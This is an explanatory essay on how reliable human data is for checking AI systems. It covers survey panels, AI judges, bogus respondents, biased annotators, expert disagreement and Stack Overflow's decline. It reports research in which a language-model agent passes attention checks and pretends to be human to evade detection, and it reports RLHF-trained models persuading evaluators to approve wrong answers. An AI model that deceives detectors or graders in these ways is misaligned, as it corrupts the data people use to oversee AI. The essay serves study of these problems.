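Suppose a shop's customers are half urban and half rural, and 60% of the urban customers and 30% of the rural ones would buy a product, for a true overall figure of 45%. A synthetic panel is 80% urban, and 70% of its simulated urban customers and 30% of its rural ones say they would buy, so it estimates 62%. Of the 17-point error, nine points come from the panel's mix of customers and eight from their simulated answers. Reweighting the panel to half urban and half rural lowers the estimate to 50%, but only real answers from urban customers can remove the remaining five-point error.

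The company runs the checks from cheapest to most expensive. It first compares the simulated customers' profiles with its own records. If reweighting the panel to match those records would cut its effective sample size to less than 1% of its members, the company should abandon the panel. Next, it runs the same panel on several language models and stops if they rank customer segments very differently. These two checks need no human answers, but passing them does not justify trusting the panel.

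To decide where it can trust the simulated panel, the company has to survey real customers and calculate how much human answers in each segment rise when simulated ones rise by one point (the slope). Tigre and Souto accept slopes between 0.5 and 1.5, though these cut-offs are conventions. In their example, the company trusts the panel for young urban women, whose slope is 1.12, but relies on the survey alone for rural women over 55, whose slope is 0.48. A constant error doesn't change the slope. A panel that overstates everyone's interest by 15 points has a slope of exactly 1, so the company should compare the averages too.

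Human answers alone are not enough to correct the panel, because people who respond to a survey may differ from those who don't. The company needs a list of everyone it invited, with a model prediction for each person and a record of who replied. It must also be plausible that people who didn't reply would have answered like those with the same recorded characteristics who did.

In simulations where this held, the correction had an average error below 0.03 as long as the company had correctly modelled either who replies or what they answer. Its 95% confidence intervals were sometimes too narrow, containing the true value as little as 88% of the time. When the decision to reply depended on the answer itself, as when unhappy customers ignore the survey, the error was about 0.23 and the intervals almost never contained the true value.

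Tigre and Souto also retract a correction formula they had proposed earlier. The term meant to adjust for the model's wrong answers cancelled out exactly, whatever its value. The formula had often seemed to work because most of the estimate came from real customers' answers.

### What correction cannot repair

A correction goes out of date when the population or the judge's behaviour changes. If the judge in the first example was 8 points too generous about March's replies and is 12 points too generous about June's, the March correction leaves June's estimate 4 points too high, and the margin of error does not reflect this error. The developer would need about 1,100 human grades from each month to have an 80% chance of detecting that change, more than twice as many as the original estimate used. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their method to certain kinds of change, but the analyst must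 know which kind has occurred.

An overall correction can also make the figures for some groups less accurate. Suppose a judge scores replies to half of users 16 points too high and replies to the other half accurately. Subtracting the average error of 8 points leaves the first group's figure 8 points too high and makes the second group's 8 points too low. Tigre and Souto cite a study by Krsteski and colleagues in which correcting the total for a simulated survey reduced the bias for white respondents by 45% but increased it for women by 59%.

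The remedy is to correct each group with its own human grades, but if the developer divides the 500 grades equally among ten groups, each group has only 50, which gives a margin of error of about 9 points. For a group with no human grades, the developer can only use a correction from the other groups, and nothing in the data shows whether that correction is right for that group.

Finally, the method treats the human labels as correct. If graders wrongly pass an extra 5% of all replies, the corrected estimate will be 5 points too high, and collecting more of the same labels will make it look more certain without removing the error. Dorner and colleagues point out that their theorem also applies to human judges. When the majority vote of crowdworkers is less accurate than the model being graded, the crowdworkers' labels can at most halve the number of expert labels needed, as with a weak AI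 judge.

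## How reliable are human measurements, and is the supply shrinking?

A developer who uses 500 human grades to correct an AI judge assumes that people graded without a model's help and were usually right. The first assumption is less safe now that graders can use language models, and it has always been somewhat uncertain whether graders are usually right. People are also posting less in some of the places where they used to share what they knew.

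### Software that fills in surveys

Many online surveys are opt-in, meaning anyone can sign up and earn a small sum for each questionnaire. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that completes such surveys without human help. One part reads the questions from the page and enters the answers, imitating human pauses, mouse movements and typing errors. The other part is a language model, usually OpenAI's o4-mini, which generates answers for an invented person using a record of its earlier answers.

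Researchers try to catch careless people and simple bots with attention checks, such as an instruction to choose a particular answer. Westwood gave the program 20 published checks, 300 times each, and it failed only 10 of the 6,000 trials. It also declined 97.7% of tasks that are easy for a language model but hard for most people, such as reciting the Constitution. Asked to type 17 if it was human and the first five digits of pi if it was a language model, it typed 17 every time.

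Completing a survey this way costs about five cents, and a typical survey pays $1.50. Someone trying to influence politics would also need few fake respondents. Westwood examined seven national polls, averaging 1,599 respondents, from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign and calculated that 10 to 52 fake respondents could have changed which candidate was ahead in each. The numbers are small because a one-point lead in a poll of that size is only 16 people.

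The program also tended to produce the result a researcher would expect. In one experiment, people say whether they would support an American strike on a country that either is or is not a democracy. In a study of real people, support was 50% for striking a non-democracy and 41% for a democracy, a gap of 9 points, compared with 34 points for the program. If the program supplied a tenth of the sample, the measured gap would rise to about 11.5 points, and the researcher would have no obvious reason to doubt it.

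These tests show what such a program can do once it is inside a survey. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that Westwood never tested whether the program could get into a well-run panel and stay there. Platforms such as Prolific and CloudResearch track each account's devices and behaviour across many surveys. One of the reply's co-authors works for Prolific and another has advised it, but the distinction is fair.

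Prolific also funded a study that looked for AI agents in actual survey data. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Most of the flagged responses were of poor quality, which suggests they came from scripted bots rather than AI agents. In a trial, Prolific's detector had correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by AI and all 124 completed by people. But Westwood notes that outsiders can't test the detector, and an agent designed to evade it might do better than the five systems in the trial. The study is decent evidence that agents had not overrun the main platforms, but it can't rule out a few that evaded detection.

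Real people who get help from a chatbot seem to be a more common problem. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025), cited by Westwood, found that 34.3% of a Prolific sample admitted using AI to answer open-ended questions. All of these people would pass an identity check. If contractors who grade chatbot replies do the same, the developer is paying human wages for model output, which may share the mistakes of the system under test.

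### Respondents who have been to space

Some human respondents don't try to answer truthfully. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research that traced many apparent bots to people abroad who spoke little English and wanted the money.

For Pew Research Center, Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested three ways of filtering out such respondents, using an opt-in survey of 11,114 people conducted just after the 2024 election. The first used trap questions about things almost nobody has done, such as visiting the International Space Station, which 10% of respondents said they had done. The second used a commercial prescreening service to check for inattentive answers and suspicious devices. The third kept only people whose name and address matched a national file of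 voters.

| | No screening | Trap questions | Prescreening | Voter file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents removed (%) | 0 | 18 | 48 | 64 |
| Said yes to at least 10 of 15 yes-or-no questions (%) | 7 | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Average advantage of being listed first (points) | 7 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Harris's lead over Trump (points) | 0 | 3 | 6 | 7 |

Trap questions and prescreening helped somewhat, but matching respondents to a voter file made the data worse. About half the respondents refused to give their name and address, and most of these people were genuine. Only 3% of those who refused said yes to ten or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed to be identified. Some bogus respondents also gave details that matched a real voter, who may have been someone else.

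The last row shows that a nearly correct total can be misleading, because errors can offset each other. Trump won the popular vote by about 2 points, so the unscreened tie was closer to the truth than any screened result. The genuine respondents included too many Harris supporters, while the bogus ones tended to say they had voted for the winner, and screening removed only the second error.

Bogus respondents distort estimates of rare experiences the most. If 1% of people have had an experience and 7% of a sample answers yes to every question, the survey estimate will be nearly 8%. If a developer uses an opt-in survey to estimate how many people a chatbot has harmed, most of the reported cases could be fraudulent.

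Pollsters can avoid most of this by choosing the respondents themselves. Pew Research Center draws home addresses at random and invites people by post. Its *Q&A* calculates that someone running five bots, each completing 200 opt-in surveys a day at $1 a survey, would earn $30,000 a month. A member of Pew's panel has one account and takes fewer than two surveys a month, at an average of $11 each, so a cheat would earn about $22 a month. Panel members can still paste in a chatbot's answers, but no one can submit thousands of them.

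This protection is expensive because Pew has to mail letters, persuade strangers to take part, and offer telephone interviews to people who dislike online surveys. Few AI developers recruit human graders this way, and randomly sampling addresses would be a poor way to find specialists such as tax lawyers.

### People who see the model's answer first

Honest people who do their own work can still judge poorly if the model has influenced them. Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answers were correct. Training the model on human feedback made its answers more convincing but no more accurate. People's rate of approving wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long passages and by 18.3% on programming tasks. User ratings of the flattering GPT-4o were misleading for a similar reason.

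Annotators face this risk whenever a model proposes a label and they only confirm or correct it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Each person checked ten tables, and the last seven counted towards the results.

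People caught 82% of errors that looked like typing mistakes and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that they had to apply the task's rules to recognise. This is bad for oversight because a capable model makes few typing mistakes, and its remaining errors are more likely to be of the last kind.

Half the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions, as one might expect given the extra work, and so missed more errors. But they also rejected fewer correct suggestions, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. Neither a bonus for the top tenth of participants nor showing people three wrong suggestions at the start made a difference.

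People who distrusted AI caught more errors than people who liked it. More than half of the participants skipped the survey about their attitudes, and they performed like the people who liked AI. A developer who hires whoever is available may therefore get less careful checkers.

Everyone in the experiment saw a suggestion, so it didn't measure how well people would have done without one. Some of the cases the rules got wrong may have been hard for people anyway. An earlier experiment, *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), found that students corrected many of a model's wrong suggestions, so annotators don't accept every suggestion they see.

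Even occasional acceptance matters, because the annotator's mistakes then coincide with the model's. For yes-or-no labels,

measured error = model's error + labels' error − 2 × share of items where both are wrong

Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 items wrong, and annotators who see its answers miss 69% of its errors but make no other mistakes. They correct 31 errors and accept 69. The model's true error rate is 10%, but its measured error rate against these labels is 3.1%. A perfect model would disagree with the labels on the 69 accepted errors, so its measured error rate would be 6.9% and it would rank below the model that suggested the labels.

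A second annotator who saw the same suggestions would not reveal the problem. Beck and colleagues note that several studies have judged labels made with suggestions by how often annotators agree, which overstates quality when the same source has influenced all the annotators. A measurement is independent only if it could have differed from the system's answer for reasons unrelated to that answer. If the system influences the measurement, the test partly compares the system with itself.

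### When experts disagree

Experts working alone often disagree too. Elmore and colleagues (2015) had 115 American pathologists diagnose breast biopsies and compared their diagnoses with the consensus of three specialists. The pathologists matched the consensus 75% of the time overall, but the rate was 96% for invasive cancer and only 48% for atypia, in which cells look abnormal but are not cancerous. A hospital that checks an AI system against one pathologist's report will therefore have a good reference for invasive cancer but a poor one for atypia.

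Suppose each expert is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no cases, and these errors are independent of each other and of the model's. By the formula above, two experts will then disagree on 18% of cases. A model with an error rate of 5% will appear to be wrong 14% of the time, and a perfect model 10% of the time. The experts' errors also shrink the measured differences between models. A model with a true error rate of 2% will appear to be wrong 11.6% of the time, so the 3-point gap between it and the 5% model will measure as 2.4 points and take more cases to detect.

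If three experts each mislabel 10% of cases independently, taking their majority view cuts the labels' error rate to 2.8%, and a model that is actually wrong 5% of the time appears to be wrong 7.5% of the time. It also triples the cost. A cheaper method is to have two experts label some of the cases, estimate their error rate from how often they disagree, and correct the model's score. In this example, the model appears to be wrong 14% of the time when checked against one expert's labels, and the correction gives (0.14 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.20) = 5%, its true error rate. The correction fails if the experts trained from the same outdated textbook, because they will make the same mistakes and seem more reliable than they are.

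In Pew's study of bogus respondents, two reviewers sorted 300 written answers into categories such as "relevant" and "gibberish". Their agreement score was 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Pew then treated 1,200 human-coded answers as ground truth and refined its instructions to GPT-4o until the model matched 89% of them. Some of the other 11% presumably reflect reviewers' mistakes or answers that fit two categories. Pushing the match towards 100% would have led the model to copy those labels too.

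When people disagree because their values differ, as they did about which posts were aggressive, an evaluator can report how often the model agrees with each group instead of a single error rate.

### The decline of Stack Overflow

For years, programmers also supplied measurements for free. When a new version of some software failed unexpectedly, someone would describe the failure on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site, and others would explain what worked. Developers of language models used these exchanges as training data.

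Stack Overflow received 207,204 questions in March 2014, its busiest month, but only 1,442 in July 2026, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026). By late October, the figure was below 1,000 a month, according to CNews' *Самый главный сайт для программистов при смерти после 19 лет процветания* (2026).

| Year | Questions | Change from previous row (%) |
|---|---|---|
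| 2016 | 2,183,926 | |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 | −39 |
| 2023 | 788,512 | −41 |
| 2024 | 398,648 | −49 |
| 2025 | 108,981 | −73 |

ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022, so the 39% fall in questions over the previous six years had other causes, probably including the site's reputation for unfriendly moderation. The fall averaged about 8% a year. At that rate, the site would have received about a million questions in 2025, nearly ten times the actual number. AI is the most likely reason for most of the difference. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of surveyed developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025.

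Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compared 26 practical-advice communities on Reddit with 90 hobby communities, before and after ChatGPT's release. Posts in the advice communities rose by an estimated 5.1% relative to the hobby communities, and the data rule out a relative fall of more than 3.4%. Text detectors found too few extra AI-written posts to hide a drop in human-written posts, even one as small as the smallest decline earlier research had reported for Reddit.

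Posts in communities for idle curiosity fell by 18%, but when Ibrahim and Zaki repeated the analysis at 66 earlier dates, they found that these communities had already been shrinking at about that rate. Without this check, the drop would have looked like an effect of ChatGPT. The main comparison covers only the first six months after ChatGPT's release, when many people had not yet tried a chatbot, but it shows that people didn't abandon every public forum at once.

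The questions that remain on Stack Overflow are harder. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used a language model to grade the difficulty of questions about Python. In the three years after ChatGPT's release, basic questions fell from about 33% of the total to 6.7%, and advanced ones rose from 15% to 53.8%. However, the total number of questions fell so sharply that AI has probably displaced advanced questions too. If Python is typical of the site, advanced questions fell from roughly 200,000 in 2022 to at most about 60,000 in 2025.

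Han and colleagues treat the remaining posts as mostly human because the site bans AI-generated ones, but they may overestimate the human share. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026) finds that wording typical of language models became more common in answers on code-heavy sites in the same network. Part of the rise came from people who had contributed throughout the period.

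Stack Overflow's head of community argues that predictions of the site's death mistake a change in how people reach knowledge for the disappearance of that knowledge (Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026)). The argument has some merit, because programmers still run into problems and many now describe them to a chatbot. The records still exist, but they are production data that only the chatbot's developer can read. Outside evaluators have therefore lost a source of information about what goes wrong with new software.

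### Fewer answers to official surveys

Response rates to government surveys have also fallen, and the decline began long before chatbots, so AI can't be the main cause. The share of eligible households answering the Current Population Survey, the source of the American unemployment rate, fell from about 90% in 2013 to about 70% in 2023. In October 2023, Britain's Office for National Statistics suspended its main unemployment estimates because too few people were answering its Labour Force Survey.

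A lower response rate biases a survey only if the people who don't answer differ from those who do. Suppose 5% of the people who answer are unemployed, compared with 8% of those who don't. The survey's unemployment figure is then 0.3 percentage points too low at a 90% response rate and 0.9 points too low at 70%. Interviewing more people who are willing to answer doesn't reduce this error. Statisticians can adjust for differences in age or region, but not for differences they can't observe.

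AI may play a larger part in the drop in responses to surveys tied to a declining website. Stack Overflow's annual developer survey drew more than 49,000 responses in 2025 and 30,903 in 2026 (Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026*), probably in part because fewer developers visit the site. Some developers have also become unwilling to work without AI, which makes it harder to measure what AI adds.

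### The knowledge collapse model

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) uses an economic model to show how a decline in shared knowledge could feed on itself. Making a good decision takes both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. A doctor who studies a case learns something of both, but she makes the effort only for what she learns about her patient, because her small contribution to general knowledge mostly benefits others.

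An AI agent that tells her what is wrong with the patient makes her own effort less worthwhile. She decides as well as before, or better, but adds less to the common stock. If X is the precision of that stock in one period, the next period's precision is

1 / (Σ² + 1/(X + λIe))

where e is each person's effort, I is the number of people who pool what they learn, λ is the general knowledge each unit of effort produces, and Σ² is how quickly the world changes. Without effort, old knowledge goes out of date. If Σ² is 0.1, a stock of 5 falls to 3.3 in one period and 2.5 in the next.

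In the model, knowledge of a particular case is useless without general knowledge. As the stock of general knowledge shrinks, people gain less from studying a case, so they study less, which shrinks the stock further. Whether this ends in collapse depends on how readily they cut their effort. Effort e has a disutility of e^α/α, and a lower α means that people respond more strongly to a change in the reward. When the stock is already small, a further tenfold fall reduces the effort needed to maintain it a hundredfold. The threshold between recovery and collapse is an α of 1.25. With an α of 1.5, people cut their effort tenfold and the stock recovers, while with an α of 1.2, they cut it about 316-fold and the stock continues towards zero.

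Below that line, society may settle at a high level of knowledge or at none, depending on how much it starts with. As AI becomes more accurate, knowledge can collapse from higher starting levels, and beyond a certain accuracy it collapses from any level. A better AI system can then leave people worse off, even though each of them was right to use it. The MIT Stone Center summarises the implied policy as a temporary moratorium on AI agents, to let public knowledge recover, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy.

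That is a drastic policy to base on how strongly people reduce their effort, which nobody has measured. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that the original paper doesn't estimate this effect and that it probably differs between fields. Doctors may go on studying cases because their profession requires it. People may also spend the time they save on harder problems and so add more to shared knowledge. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no overlapping generations, so it leaves out older people who remember what the young have not learned.

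The basic model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. This is already false in mathematics, where AI systems have produced proofs that anyone can use. Acemoglu and colleagues consider a version in which AI generates some knowledge without human effort. In that version, general knowledge can still decline, but not to zero. Software may be an intermediate case. A coding agent can make a real measurement by running a new program and observing how it fails, but the result helps nobody else if it stays in a private log.

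Stack Overflow's decline fits the mechanism's prediction that people contribute less, but it isn't evidence that AI gets worse as the stock shrinks, which the mechanism also predicts. The model's least controversial result is that better pooling of what people learn always helps.

### A market for what people know

AI developers now pay for much of the data they used to collect for free. OpenAI made a deal with Stack Overflow in 2024 to use its content, and Reddit's data licensing brought in $36 million in one quarter, according to PPC Land. Other companies hire specialists to produce new material. Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other professionals to write and grade answers for AI developers, said in October 2025 that it was paying them more than $1.5 million a day.

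Payment gives people an incentive that the knowledge collapse model leaves out. It can also produce data that forums never had, such as a specialist's detailed reasons for rejecting an answer. The total supply of human measurements may therefore be growing even as the public supply shrinks.

A company that has paid for 10,000 expert answers has little reason to publish them. Unpublished answers can improve the company's own models and tests, but outside evaluators can't use them. Buyers also choose the questions, so they can't commission answers to problems they don't know exist. People brought such problems to Stack Overflow.

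### Protecting the measurements

The surest way to keep a model from influencing an annotator is to record her judgement before she sees the model's. This takes longer than having her review the model's suggestions, so a developer might do it only for a random sample of items and use those to estimate how many errors go uncorrected in the rest.

Identity checks are of limited use. Westwood suggests adapting the technology that websites use to verify a visitor's age, but notes that it can't guarantee that the verified person then answers the questions. Honest people may also be the ones who refuse identity checks, judging by Pew's experience with the voter file. A platform that has followed an account for years can learn more from its history than from a name and address. Westwood wants researchers to demand details of that history from survey companies, including how many surveys each person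 has recently taken and how many checks they have failed.

Meeting people in person makes it much harder for software to take their place, though an interviewer can still invent answers. Westwood suggests that researchers who need especially reliable data consider recruiting people from lists of addresses, as Pew does, and that social scientists may eventually need to reinvest in other methods, such as face-to-face interviews and student samples. Andrew Gordon, who led the Prolific study, told Retraction Watch that abandoning online surveys for interviews would be "extremely regressive", because in-person samples are usually less diverse. That is a good objection to testing whichever students are on campus, but it applies much less to a national survey that sends interviewers to randomly chosen homes. Such surveys need steady funding, which the household surveys behind poverty maps have just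 lost.

A provenance record for a label would show who gave it, when, how long they took and whether they had already seen a model's answer. An analyst could use the record to set aside suspect data later, though it can't stop anyone from cheating. Pew could compare its three methods only because it had let every respondent finish the survey and recorded which checks each one failed. If it had rejected people at the start, as companies normally do, it would not have learned that the voter file check removed mostly genuine respondents.

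Higher pay doesn't reliably make people work more carefully. The bonus in Beck and colleagues' experiment had no effect, perhaps because people were already trying and more effort didn't help with the hard tables. The bonus was also only £0.75, and nine out of ten participants could not win it. Pay has more effect on who takes part, as METR found when it cut its rate and struggled to recruit developers. A high fee also attracts fraud if there is no limit on participation. Pew pays $11, more than seven times as much as Westwood's typical survey, but it is a poor target for fraud because nobody can collect the fee more than about twice a month.
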